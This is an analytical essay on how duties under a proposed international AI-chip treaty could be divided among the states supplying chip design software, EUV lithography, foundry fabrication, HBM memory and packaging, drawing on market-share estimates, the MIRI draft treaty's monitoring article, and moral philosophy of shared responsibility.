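# Dividing treaty duties among the states that supply AI chips: design, fabrication, equipment and memory

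## How an AI chip is made, and what a treaty could ask of its makers

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running artificial intelligence models. It consists of logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, and stacks of fast memory, joined in one package. No country makes such chips alone. American companies design most of them, using largely American software. A Taiwanese company makes the logic dies and assembles the package, using machines from the Netherlands, Japan and elsewhere. Most of the memory comes from South Korea. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are the main supplier states, meaning states whose territory or firms provide an input that AI chips need. The term includes Taiwan, although most governments do not recognise it as a state.

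People who want to govern AI are interested in this arrangement because hardware is easier to control than anything else that goes into an AI model. Anyone can copy data, algorithms or a trained model at almost no cost. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why computing power is easier to control: large-scale AI is detectable because it needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity; sellers can withhold chips because they are physical objects; outsiders can measure how much computing power there is; and a few companies dominate several steps of chip production.

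No international agreement that uses these facts is in force. There are only national export controls, mainly American, and proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a complete treaty text. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt work towards AI far more capable than people. Any such treaty has to rely on the supplier states, and anyone dividing duties among them needs to know what each one contributes.

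### From design to finished package

To design a chip such as the B300, engineers at the American company Nvidia describe what it should do, and electronic design automation (EDA) software turns the description into a layout of billions of transistors that a factory can manufacture. According to *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026), every advanced chip in the world depends on EDA software from three companies: Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. The first two are American. Siemens is German, but its EDA business was the American firm Mentor Graphics until Siemens bought it in 2017, so a treaty's drafters would have to decide which government is responsible for it. The software also ties the design to a factory. ABI Research reports that in September 2025 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC expanded its partnerships with all three companies to certify its latest design workflows.

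TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. It builds up the circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that it later cuts into dies. It prints the patterns with light, a process called lithography, and shorter wavelengths print finer lines. TSMC uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for the finest layers. For other layers, the previous generation of lithography, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV), is enough.

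EUV light is difficult to make. According to ASML's *Our business strategy*, laser pulses strike tiny droplets of tin in a near vacuum and turn them into plasma. The plasma is 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun and gives off the EUV light. The latest machines repeat this process 60,000 times a second. Nearly every material absorbs EUV light, so mirrors with more than 100 layers have to direct it to the wafer.

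ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of these machines, but some of the parts that are hardest to make come from Germany. Zeiss makes the mirrors and Trumpf makes the lasers. Zeiss's semiconductor arm is the sole supplier of ASML's optics, according to an essay on longform.social about ASML's annual report for 2025. heise online's *Lithography systems* reports that ASML can raise its output only gradually because it depends on suppliers such as these two. The usual list of five states leaves out Germany, though a German refusal could stop the supply of new EUV machines about as surely as a Dutch one. Japan supplies other equipment. Tokyo Electron, for example, makes the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive film and develop it after exposure. American firms such as Applied Materials and Lam Research make other tools for the same factories.

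Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing process, or node, with a length in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer process. The research group Epoch AI lists TSMC's 4N and 4NP processes for Nvidia's two most recent chip generations as of 2025, 5 nanometres for Google's TPUv6 and Amazon's Trainium2, and 3 nanometres for AMD's MI350 and Google's TPUv7. TSMC has a larger share of production at these advanced nodes than of the foundry market as a whole. Across all nodes, it had 72.5% of the market in the second quarter of 2026 and Samsung of South Korea had 5.9%, according to data from the research firm TrendForce reported by Focus Taiwan. Citing the same data, 蘇 (2026), in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, puts the share of China's SMIC at 5.4%.

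Intel and Samsung compete with TSMC at the leading edge. Both had 2-nanometre chips on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Those chips were a laptop processor and a phone processor, however, and releasing them first does not show that either company could take over Nvidia's orders. Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025* found that customers had no alternative to TSMC at comparable volume and yield (the share of dies that work). Samsung's yields were too low for it to take large orders, and Intel did not expect to reach standard yields on its newest process until 2027.

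The chip's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made elsewhere. It consists of layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, stacked and placed beside the logic die to feed it data quickly. The B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, more than double the 141 on Nvidia's earlier H200, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Three companies make nearly all HBM: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron of the United States. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix's share of the market fell from 64% to 50% while Samsung's more than doubled, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). The two Korean firms' combined share changed little, from 79% to 83%, which makes the state a steadier unit for a treaty than the company.

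Memory has also begun to need advanced logic. Each memory stack sits on a base die that connects the memory layers to the processor. For HBM4, the newest generation, Samsung makes that die on its own 4-nanometre foundry process (박, 2026, *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*). Makers of memory and logic chips both use EUV machines, and heise online's figures for 2026 show about half of ASML's revenue coming from each group.

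Advanced packaging combines logic and memory. TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring with far denser connections than conventional packaging can achieve. The packaged chips are then tested and assembled into servers. Epoch AI estimates that the foundry makes the logic dies roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging takes place roughly 8 weeks before. Finished chips would therefore keep shipping for about four months after a treaty halted logic die production, but for only about two months after it halted packaging.

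The market shares at each step are based on revenue in some rows and manufacturing capacity in others, so adding them up or comparing them would be misleading.

| Step | Leading firms and home states | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Design software (EDA) | Synopsys and Cadence (United States), Siemens EDA (Germany) | Over 85% together (Kundojjala and colleagues) |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | All of them (Scher and colleagues) |
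| Advanced-node fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90% (Epoch AI) |
| HBM, second quarter of 2026 | SK hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | 50%, 33% and 18%, rounded (Counterpoint Research) |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | The leading AI chips rely on CoWoS (Epoch AI) |

### How much of each input goes into AI chips

Treaty drafters need to know who holds a large share of each production step, and also how much of that step serves AI. Epoch AI estimated the second for 2025 from the portion of world supply used by the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, all American). They used over 90% of the HBM, measured by value, and over 90% of CoWoS packaging capacity, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. The rest of the logic went into products such as phones, personal computers and networking equipment.

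These figures are estimates. Companies report revenue but seldom units, so Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from revenue, used die sizes, yields and memory per chip (many of them also estimates) to calculate how much of each component the chips required, and divided that by an estimate of total supply. It shifted the supply period for each component to allow for the weeks between manufacture and shipment. Total supply of advanced logic came to between 3.2 and 3.5 million wafers, of which the four designers used an estimated 400,000 or so. Epoch AI's later explorer gives somewhat lower shares, about 11% for logic and 80–85% for CoWoS once TSMC had expanded its capacity. The gap between logic and the other two inputs is far too wide for errors in these estimates to close.

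Counting HBM stacks or CoWoS wafers under a treaty would come close to counting AI chips, and would disturb few other industries. A count of advanced logic wafers would include mostly parts for telephones, so inspectors would have to pick out the minority that matter. This is feasible because a foundry knows which design it is printing, but it would intrude more on customers who have nothing to do with AI. Epoch AI expects AI to take a larger share of advanced capacity as Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moves to 3 nanometres.

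### Six kinds of duty

Companies make the chips, so a supplier state's duties would consist of what it requires of its companies, what it lets outsiders do on its territory and what it pays for. Existing controls and published proposals suggest six kinds of duty.

The most familiar duty is refusing sales. According to Epoch AI, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new American export controls effectively closed that market to the Korean company. Refusal works only if the other suppliers of the same input also refuse, so before signing, a state with a neighboring rival will want to know whether that rival will refuse too.

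Refusing some buyers requires knowing who they are, so a second duty is to have companies check their customers. A foundry would find out who the real buyer was before making the dies, and an equipment maker would find out where its machine would be installed. For finished chips, the MIRI draft would have governments make reasonable efforts to monitor sales, so that nobody builds a large unmonitored cluster through small purchases.

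A third duty is to count and report output. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips, and the MIRI draft would require each party to file a register of its large chip clusters, with serial numbers where available, within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. Makers further up the supply chain could file similar reports, which could be checked against one another. Suppose South Korea's memory makers reported selling 288 million gigabytes of HBM for B300s, and Taiwan's packaging plant reported 900,000 finished chips. At 288 gigabytes each, those chips would account for 259.2 million gigabytes, leaving a gap of 28.8 million that neither country could have found from its own records. The missing memory might be broken, in a warehouse or on its way to an undeclared factory, and it would take an inspection to find out.

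The fourth duty is to admit inspectors. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out that physical inspection needs no new technology and could begin at once if states grant access. They were writing mainly about data centres, but they also name monitoring of fabrication plants as one way to establish where chips are at the outset. Inspection is a heavy demand on a chip factory because its process recipes are very valuable to competitors. Sastry and colleagues count leaks of commercial secrets among the main risks of governing AI through hardware.

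Building security features into the chips would make some of these visits unnecessary. A chip could prove its rough location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in its reply limits how far away it can be. Scher and Thiergart explain that the weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers, because anyone who extracts the key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else. The MIRI draft also allows for mechanisms that would disable a chip remotely. Its notes adopt an earlier estimate that it would take two to five years to develop versions that a capable state could not easily defeat. This fifth duty would fall first on the designers, most of them American, but the foundry and the packaging plant would have to build the feature as designed, and inspectors would need a way to confirm that they had.

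The sixth duty is to pay for the inspectorate and for the losses that the other five duties impose on companies. It is the only duty a state can take on without owning any part of the supply chain, so it can help even out a division that would otherwise depend on where factories happen to be.

### What Article VI of the MIRI draft would monitor

Article VI of the MIRI draft combines several of these duties. A new organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, would coordinate the monitoring of plants that make or might make AI chips, and of key inputs to them. The aim is to track every new chip from manufacture until it reaches a declared data centre, and to prevent anyone from setting up a secret supply chain. Monitoring would begin with fabrication and cover HBM, logic chips, testing, packaging and assembly, and an annex would set out the details. If a plant lacked acceptable monitoring, it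 would have to stop making AI chips until this was fixed.

The rules on sales would be stricter for chipmaking equipment than for chips. Parties could normally trade AI chips among themselves, with the technical body keeping track. Each transfer of chipmaking equipment, even between parties, would need the agreement of every member of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China. Sales of either to outsiders would face a presumption of denial. Scher and colleagues sensibly justify the difference on the grounds that AI chips last a few years, whereas a factory can make them for many, and that a state might join the treaty, build up its industry with imported equipment and then withdraw. To guard against the same danger, the council could also cap the world's yearly output of AI chips.

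The case for feasibility depends on the supply chain being narrow. According to the draft's notes, most AI chips are made with versions of one TSMC process that probably only two or three plants can run, and the chips' large HBM capacity helps distinguish them from other products. The notes acknowledge that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. They also cite the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles as a precedent, since it let inspectors weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles leaving a former missile plant. Chips would be harder to inspect than missile stages, which are difficult to hide in a lorry, because a chip's capabilities are not visible from the outside. The draft therefore leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that has not been written.

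The draft's list of things to monitor omits electronic design automation (EDA) software, which is used to design chips. Its definition of chipmaking equipment ranges from lithography to packaging tools but does not mention EDA, although a separate article restricts research into more powerful AI chips. The article on production therefore gives the least attention to design, the step at which the United States is strongest.

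Article VI also does not divide the work among the supplier states. Its obligations apply to all parties equally or to the technical body, so the burdens would depend on where the industry is located. Taiwan and South Korea would have the most factories to open to inspectors. The Netherlands and Japan would need American and Chinese consent for each machine they exported. Members of the Executive Council would fund the regular budget, so South Korea could have to admit inspectors to its memory plants while owing nothing towards their wages. The draft contains no argument that these shares are right and no rule for working out the right ones.

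## Choosing a ground for the division

A division of duties needs a ground, meaning a fact about a state that justifies giving it a larger or smaller duty than others. Philosophers who write about shared responsibility often cite four such facts: what someone contributed to a harm, how well they could have prevented it, how much they gained from the activity behind it, and what they knew. Climate law uses two of them in its principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, under which states' duties may vary with contribution and capacity. The philosophical arguments come from work on world poverty, sweatshops and rescues from flooded mines. These cases differ a lot from chip manufacturing, and some of the arguments apply to it better than others.

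### Responsibility without blame

David Miller's *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001) is about what he calls remedial responsibility. Someone who is remedially responsible for a bad situation has a greater obligation than others to put it right. They can have this obligation without being to blame. For example, if a chemical firm poisons a well and then goes bankrupt, someone else still has to bring the villagers water.

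Miller finds that somebody by looking for connections. A person or a state may have caused the suffering, be morally at fault for it, have benefited from it, be able to relieve it, or belong to the same community as the people who suffer. Any of these can be enough. When several agents have different connections, Miller relies on judgement rather than a formula to decide which is stronger. Brooks (2002), in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, objects that states which caused the suffering, and are to blame for it, may end up with no duty to relieve it. He adds that no international mechanism makes the responsible states carry out their duties. Miller accepts such a loose test because he thinks finding someone to relieve the suffering matters more than finding the ideal person. In a passage that Brooks quotes, he calls it "morally intolerable" to let remediable suffering continue.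 A treaty could supply the missing mechanism, but its drafters would still have to make sure that the states at fault were given duties.

Iris Marion Young's *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005) begins with a clothing supply chain. The American retailer J.C. Penney buys garments through an American importer, which sends the specifications to a Filipino exporter. The exporter hires a contractor, who divides the work among many small factories, and these give some of it to people sewing at home. Shoppers can truthfully say that they never mistreated anyone. Under the usual way of assigning responsibility, which Young calls the liability model, one blames the agent whose voluntary and informed act caused the harm and by implication clears everyone else. She keeps this model for the manager who has workers beaten. For the others she proposes a social connection model, in which everyone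 whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a responsibility to change it. This responsibility carries no blame and mainly concerns the future, and people can discharge it only by acting together.

In the 2005 text, Young mostly leaves open how much each participant owes, but mentions that power makes a difference. In the full article (2006), Young names four parameters. Power is influence over the process, and a famous brand has more of it than a subcontractor close to bankruptcy. People have privilege if they benefit from the arrangement and could adapt to a change without real hardship. Interest is a stake in changing things, which gives even the victims a part to play, since garment workers know the factories and want them reformed more than anyone. Collective ability is how easily people can act through bodies they already have, such as unions or shareholders' groups.

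Power corresponds closely to capacity, and privilege to benefit. Interest does little to distinguish the supplier states, because all of them would suffer from an AI disaster. Collective ability is a reason to ask more of governments that already run export licensing offices.

Young abandons proportional shares because nobody can trace which shopper or contractor caused which part of the injustice. That reason is weaker for chips, because their few makers hold contracts with one another, although nobody can trace which of several hundred thousand chips made a model dangerous. A drafter can therefore adopt Young's forward-looking responsibility, which assigns no blame, without accepting that contributions can't be measured.

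### Enabling as distinct from doing

Chip suppliers do not train dangerous models themselves; others later choose to do so. In *Responding to Global Poverty* (2016), Barry and Øverland classify conduct like the suppliers' as enabling harm, which they place between doing harm and allowing it. They ask whether the agent performed an action relevant to the harm, and whether a complete causal process runs from that action to the harm. A person who pushes a boulder onto someone's house does harm, because both conditions are met. A person who watches it roll allows harm, because they performed no relevant action. A person who pulls away a barrier that would have stopped the boulder enables harm, because they acted but the process that crushes the house began elsewhere. Supplying a weapon to someone who then uses it is also enabling. Barry and Øverland give the example of an affluent country that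 sells arms to a dictator who terrorises the population. They consider supplying the means of harm a particularly troubling way of contributing to it when the seller knows how they will be used.

Some philosophers treat enabling as a kind of allowing, which would put the arms seller no closer to the killing than a bystander. This is somewhat plausible for a person who removes a barrier, but much less so for one who made and sold the weapon. Barry and Øverland's *Responding to Global Poverty* partly explains the three categories by the burdens that agents may have to bear. A reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that these burdens already depend on how far each agent was causally involved. The explanation may well be circular, but a treaty needs only the ordering, with enablers owing more than bystanders and less than those who do the harm.

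Enabler responsibility is the responsibility a state bears for supplying the means by which others create AI risk. Comparing chip suppliers to arms suppliers overstates this responsibility, because weapons exist to injure people, while most AI chips do work that their buyers and the public want. A chip seller also has to learn the intended use from the customer, whereas an arms seller can guess it from the product.

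### Causal contribution and capacity

Treaty duties could be divided according to each state's contribution to AI chips. The case for this rests on a widely held view, described in *Applying the contribution principle* (Barry, 2005), that people are responsible for addressing acute deprivations to the extent that they have contributed to them. Counting inputs would put the United States first, because its firms design most AI chips, sell most of the design software, and make many of the factory tools and some of the memory. If the test is instead whether the chips could exist without a state's input, the Netherlands ranks equally with Taiwan, because the chips cannot be made without one kind of Dutch machine.

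The main difficulty with dividing duties by causal contribution is that every event has too many causes. Wenar (2006), in *Responsibility and Severe Poverty*, imagines one car running into the back of another. The rear driver was too close, but the front driver also braked, perhaps because a rabbit jumped out, and the rear driver was late because of a phone call. All of these are causes in the philosopher's sense, and causation alone doesn't single out the rear driver. Likewise, an AI chip needs electricity, clean water and truck drivers as well as EUV machines. Barry and Øverland's account helps shorten the list, since a drafter can count only those who knowingly supply means specific to the danger, which excludes the water company. Half a dozen states still remain, including Germany, which supplies mirrors and lasers, and contribution alone gives little reason to rank one above another.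 Contribution is therefore more useful for deciding which states belong in the treaty than for deciding how much each should do.

Barry also asks what people should do if they accept the principle but do not know whether they contributed, or how much. Courts have rules on the burden and standard of proof for such cases, and states would have to agree on rules of their own.

Wenar's own answer to the car puzzle is a separate ground for dividing duties. He argues that we hold the rear driver responsible because that driver can most easily prevent the collision. The same principle explains why powered boats must keep clear of sailing ships, why aeroplanes must keep clear of balloons, and why we ask people holding guns not to shoot instead of asking everyone else to wear armour. Wenar does not require anyone to bear an excessive burden. For example, you must wade into a pond to save a drowning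 child, but not if you would probably drown yourself. He adds that how much is excessive presumably depends on the size of the threat.

Dividing duties by capacity would give Taiwan the largest one. If Taiwan halted packaging, shipments of the leading AI chips would stop in about two months, whereas a Dutch refusal to export new machines would leave every installed machine running. The objection is that Taiwan would be penalized for building an industry that others could not match, with both the largest duty and the largest loss of business. Wenar's principle partly answers this, because it concerns who can prevent a harm most *easily*. A halt that wrecked Taiwan's economy would not be easy in his sense, however quickly it worked. Other states could also share Taiwan's losses, and a duty that would have been excessive for Taiwan alone might then be reasonable.

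Wenar also explains why rules often assign responsibility to a role. The law holds the trailing driver responsible in every rear-end collision, even in the rare case where the leading driver could have avoided it more easily, because simple public rules let people coordinate. By the same reasoning, a treaty should place a duty on "the state where packaging takes place" rather than on Taiwan by name.

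### Benefit and knowledge

Duties are often thought to fall on those who profit, because participants who share the gains from an activity have a weak claim to leave its risks and precautions to others. Young, writing on privilege, adds that people who do well out of an arrangement can usually adapt to changes in it without serious hardship. Dividing duties by profit would put the largest burden on the United States, home of the four largest AI chip designers, which sell the finished product under their own names. Taiwan and South Korea also gain a great deal, so they would bear part of the burden too.

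Nvidia could fairly object to a demand for compensation, since it profits from useful chips rather than disasters and, if it earns its money honestly, has taken nothing from anyone. That objection is a poor answer to a demand for precautions, which airlines, drug companies and nuclear power stations all pay for out of lawful revenue, usually before anyone has been hurt. Profit is also a limited ground because it doesn't show what a state is able to do; a rich designer cannot inspect a memory plant in South Korea, for example.

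Knowledge matters because it separates an innocent supplier from an accomplice. Suppliers closest to the finished product know the most. The designer deals with the companies that buy its chips. The foundry knows the design but may not know who ordered it through an intermediary. The packaging plant knows how much memory goes into each unit. An equipment maker knows where its machine is but perhaps little about the wafers it processes five years later. Dividing duties by knowledge would therefore give American designers the heaviest duties to check and report on their customers.

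If responsibility grows with knowledge, suppliers may avoid it by not asking questions. The philosopher Derek Parfit offers a reply in an unpublished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988). He distinguishes what would be right given all the facts from what is right given what the agent has reason to believe. The second should guide us, and it depends on what we *ought* to believe, so unreasonable beliefs are no excuse. A chip designer that receives a very large order from a company founded last month has reason to be suspicious, even if none of its staff are.

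Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) discuss a similar problem in software in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. One company trains a model, another adapts it, and a bank uses it without knowing about weaknesses that its makers may have kept confidential. They suggest allocating responsibility by contribution, knowledge, control and preventive capacity, with the user still primarily responsible. With chips, the toolmaker rather than the user lacks information, so a treaty would need information to travel back from the data centre as well as forward from the factory.

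### "Our part alone harms no one"

A Dutch minister could truthfully say that no lithography machine has ever trained a dangerous model, and a Korean minister could say the same of memory. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) argues against this kind of excuse, using the example of a flooded mine.

Parfit concludes that dividing the total result among the participants is a mistake. Suppose a hundred miners will drown unless four people stand on a platform to work a lift. Only four people are available, and you are one of them, but you could go elsewhere and save fifty others by yourself. If you credit each rescuer with a quarter of the result, you save only twenty-five people by staying, so you should leave. But then the hundred miners die and only fifty people are saved. Parfit instead judges each person's contribution by what would have happened had that person acted differently, so each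 of the four saves all hundred, with the help of the others.

The same reasoning applies to harm. If four people must each turn a key to open a floodgate, and all four do, each is responsible for drowning everyone below. None can plead that turning one key alone would have been harmless, because the others turned theirs too. The supplier of an indispensable input, one without which no advanced AI chips can be made in the period considered, is in the same position. If there are five such suppliers, none can claim responsibility for only a fifth of the harm. Parfit's test therefore shows that each has a strong reason to act, but dividing a budget among them requires a different calculation, because five suppliers each responsible for the whole would have shares totalling 500%.

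The excuse of having made no difference is harder to dismiss when there are more contributors than the harm requires. Parfit imagines two gunmen who shoot a man at the same moment. Either shot would have killed him, so neither gunman made a difference. In 1984 Parfit said that each acted wrongly because they killed the man together. To avoid implicating the whole world, he defined the guilty group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This definition works for the gunmen but badly for a supply chain. If the Netherlands and Taiwan could each have stopped the chips alone, each is already a smallest group. Two states that sell the same replaceable input form a group of two, which is not the smallest, so the definition does not count them as guilty. Parfit admitted that in some cases there is no one smallest group.

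According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), Eggleston objects that the idea commits Parfit to caring about mere participation, which is inconsistent with Parfit's reasons for refusing to divide the total. Parfit had changed his mind by 1988. In the later draft he holds that we never need to appeal to what groups do together, because the expected effects of single acts are enough. If the gunmen agreed beforehand that both would shoot, each made the other's shot more likely by agreeing. If neither knew about the other, each attempted murder.

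The later view suits chip suppliers better, because they plan around one another. TSMC plans factories around machines that it expects ASML to deliver, and the design software companies certify their tools for TSMC's processes. Each firm's commitment makes the others more likely to invest, and the firm causes that effect even where a rival could have replaced it.

A supplier might argue that each sale is too small to matter, since no single crate of memory makes a model dangerous. Parfit answers this kind of argument with a case in which each of a thousand torturers presses a button that slightly increases the pain of each of a thousand victims. No single press makes a difference that anyone can feel, yet the victims end up in agony. Small probabilities also add up. A nuclear engineer who ignored every one-in-a-million daily chance of catastrophe, across many components and many reactors,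 would soon have a catastrophe. A state that licenses thousands of shipments should therefore judge its licensing policy as a whole rather than each shipment separately.

### "If we refuse, someone else will sell"

This excuse is better, and Parfit acknowledges its merit. Suppose you are one of five people who arrive to save the hundred miners, and four are enough. You should save ten people elsewhere instead, because the other four will save the miners without you. Selling what another would certainly have sold does no harm in the sense that matters for deciding what to do, just as rescuing someone whom another person would certainly have rescued does no good.

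In the 1988 draft, Parfit considers cases in which one person's better choice achieves nothing unless others choose likewise. If that choice requires no sacrifice, you should make it even on the slightest chance that enough others will too, since it cannot make things worse and may make them better. If it does require a sacrifice, that sacrifice may be wasted if you act alone, so what you should do depends on what you can expect from the others.

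Suppose two states can each supply enough of an input for a million chips a year to a buyer outside the treaty, and refusing would cost either of them $2 billion. If the rival is sure to sell, refusing prevents no chips. If there is a one in ten chance that the rival also refuses, refusing prevents 100,000 chips on average, at a cost of $20,000 each. A treaty that raised that chance to nine in ten would lower the cost to about $2,200 per chip. A sole supplier that gave up the same $2 billion would prevent all million chips, at $2,000 each, whatever other states did. The excuse that a rival would sell anyway is therefore reasonable for a substitutable input, meaning one that suppliers in more than one state can provide, but only until those states jointly commit to refuse. That makes it a reason to sign alongside rivals rather than a good reason not to sign.

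ASML cannot use the excuse for EUV machines, because no one else makes them. TSMC has little use for it as long as Samsung and Intel cannot match its volume and yield. In memory, SK hynix and Samsung can each point to the other, but the South Korean government can bind both, so the state itself can point only to Micron. On current revenue shares, Micron would have to produce more than five times its current output to replace the two Korean firms, while they would need to grow by only a little over a fifth to replace Micron. The excuse is therefore weak for South Korea and fairly good for the United States. For Japanese and American factory tools, its strength varies by machine.

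Design may be the easiest input to replace, since a buyer refused Nvidia's chips can commission its own, as Google and Amazon have done for other reasons. Such a buyer would still need a foundry. Dividing duties by benefit or by knowledge would burden the United States most, but because it is strongest in design, it also has a better claim than the other states to the excuse that buyers could replace what it supplies.

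The effect of a refusal to supply also depends on how quickly and how well a rival can replace the input. A refusal causes a four-year delay if a rival needs that long to fill the gap, and it still prevents part of the harm if the substitute is half as good. But a refusal also gives customers a reason to finance a competitor. China's emerging supply chain makes this a practical concern, and an input that is indispensable when a treaty is signed may be replaceable by the time someone breaks it.

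### Who must act and who must pay

Only the state that controls a plant can open it, order it to stop or punish its managers, so duties to act have to follow capacity. Any state can contribute money, so a treaty can use benefit to decide who pays without changing who acts. Suppose that Taiwan stops packaging chips for buyers who refuse inspection, and TSMC loses $3 billion in profit. Under a treaty that assigned duties by capacity alone, Taiwan would also bear that loss. If payment followed benefit, the United States would cover much of it because its designers sell the finished chips, and Taiwan would find it harder to call its duty excessive.

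*Distributing Responsibility* (Tadros 2020) describes a widespread view that the fairness of making someone pay compensation varies with their responsibility for the harm. That view does not rule out charging the United States when it has done nothing wrong, because it would be paying its share of a precaution, not damages. Payments for prevention and liability for a breach still need separate rules. Brooks's complaint against Miller is a warning here, since a state that caused real harm should not be able to treat its regular contribution as a settlement.

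Each government must then decide how to raise the money at home. Collins (2015), in *Distributing States' Duties*, argues that a state should, as far as possible, pass on the costs of a duty according to the reasons it has that duty. If the United States pays because its chip designers profit, a levy on chip sales fits that reason better than a general tax.

Some burdens fall on the state where the factory is, whoever pays. An inspector who has seen one of TSMC's process recipes will still know it after leaving. If it leaked, other states could compensate TSMC, but Taiwan would still have lost part of its lead. This is a reason to limit what inspectors may see as well as to insure against leaks.

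## Measuring each state's contribution

A treaty that ties duties to contribution, capacity or benefit needs figures for them, and the available measures rank the supplier states very differently. South Korea's share of the same burden can be a half based on the cost of its memory, or a sixth based on how many chips could exist without it.

### Who can stop production alone

Economists traditionally assume that contributions to a public good add up, as when neighbours each give money towards a playground. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1983) describes two other possibilities. Under a weakest-link rule, the amount provided equals the smallest contribution, so any participant can reduce it to zero by contributing nothing. Under a best-shot rule, it equals the largest contribution, and the smaller ones make no difference.

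Chip production follows the weakest-link rule, X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is the amount that participant i supplies (Hirshleifer's correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, 1985). Suppose that in one quarter TSMC makes enough logic dies for a million AI chips and has packaging capacity for 900,000, while the memory makers deliver enough HBM for 800,000. Only 800,000 chips can be finished, and the spare dies go into storage.

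Refusals combine in the opposite way. The largest single refusal determines how far output falls, because output is limited by the scarcest input. If Taiwan withholds everything, production stops, and a refusal by the Netherlands as well changes nothing. Stopping chip production is therefore a best-shot problem among the suppliers of indispensable inputs.

For a substitutable input, the effect of one state's refusal to supply depends on how much spare capacity the other suppliers have. If each supplier could meet the whole demand, a refusal would have no effect unless all of them refused. If none has spare capacity, each refusal removes only the refuser's own output. HBM is closer to this second case for now, so a Korean refusal would remove about four-fifths of the supply, and an American refusal would remove Micron's share, about one-fifth.

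In Hirshleifer's analysis, people who supply these goods voluntarily fall less far short of the ideal amount under the weakest-link rule than under simple addition, and further short under the best-shot rule. The best-shot result is a problem for a treaty that relies on blocking power. If five states could each halt production alone, each has a reason to wait for another to do it and lose the sales. If a treaty only recognised that Taiwan and the Netherlands could each stop the chips, it's possible that neither would. The treaty would therefore have to name the state that must act.

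### How soon a refusal takes effect

Blocking power also depends on time. The table combines each state's share of the input with Epoch AI's estimates of the lag between each step and shipment. The packaging share comes from an economist's study of concentration along the AI supply chain (Akimitsu 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*).

| Input | Whose refusal would cut it | When shipments would fall |
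|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan, by about 90% | After about 8 weeks |
| HBM | South Korea, by about 80% | After at least 8 weeks, later if buyers hold stocks |
| Advanced logic | Taiwan, by about 90% | After about 16 weeks |
| EUV machines | The Netherlands, by 100% | After years, because installed machines keep running |

These figures give a rough estimate of each refusal's effect in its first year, assuming that output is steady, nobody holds stocks, and the remaining suppliers continue at their present rate. A halt to Taiwanese packaging would cut shipments by 90% for 44 of the 52 weeks, removing 76% of the year's chips. A Korean halt to HBM would remove 68%, and a Taiwanese halt to logic alone would remove 62%. A Dutch halt to new machines would remove almost none, but it would stop the industry from growing and would reduce output over the years as existing machines wore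 out.

A refusal has less effect if buyers see it coming and build up stocks. In the last quarter of 2024, about 38% of the world's HBM went to buyers other than the four large American designers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, which links this to reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling before new American export controls. If buyers had stored eight weeks' worth of Korean memory, the first-year effect of a Korean refusal would fall from 68% to 55%. But a state that has no advanced factory yet has no installed machines to rely on, so a Dutch refusal to supply them would stop its project on the first day.

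### What each state earns from a chip

Money is easier to measure than blocking power. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the components in every AI chip from the four large designers and multiplied it by the number of chips made each quarter. In the last quarter of 2025, memory made up 63% of the cost, packaging 15%, logic dies 13%, and auxiliary parts such as power delivery 10%. (Rounding brings the total to 101%.) These estimates are rough, and memory's share could be as low as 54% or as high as 73% if memory costs were at one end of their plausible range and all other costs were at the opposite end.

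One way to divide these costs among states is to assign South Korea four-fifths of the memory cost, or about 50% of the total, and the United States the remaining fifth, about 13%, for Micron's share. South Korea's portion rises to 52% if the Korean firms' share of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 is used instead of four-fifths. That share was about 82% after scaling the rounded figures to total 100. Taiwan gets 28% for packaging and logic combined. The auxiliary parts do not clearly belong to any state. The Netherlands and Japan get nothing, because a lithography machine is not a component of a chip.

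Component costs can rise without any change in who could stop production. Memory was 52% of component costs at the start of 2024. If South Korea's share of memory is held at four-fifths, its portion of the total grew from 42% to 50% in less than two years, partly because newer chips carry more memory. If Korean firms raised their prices, their government's duties would also grow. That is reasonable when sharing costs according to benefit, but it is an odd basis for deciding who opens factories to inspectors.

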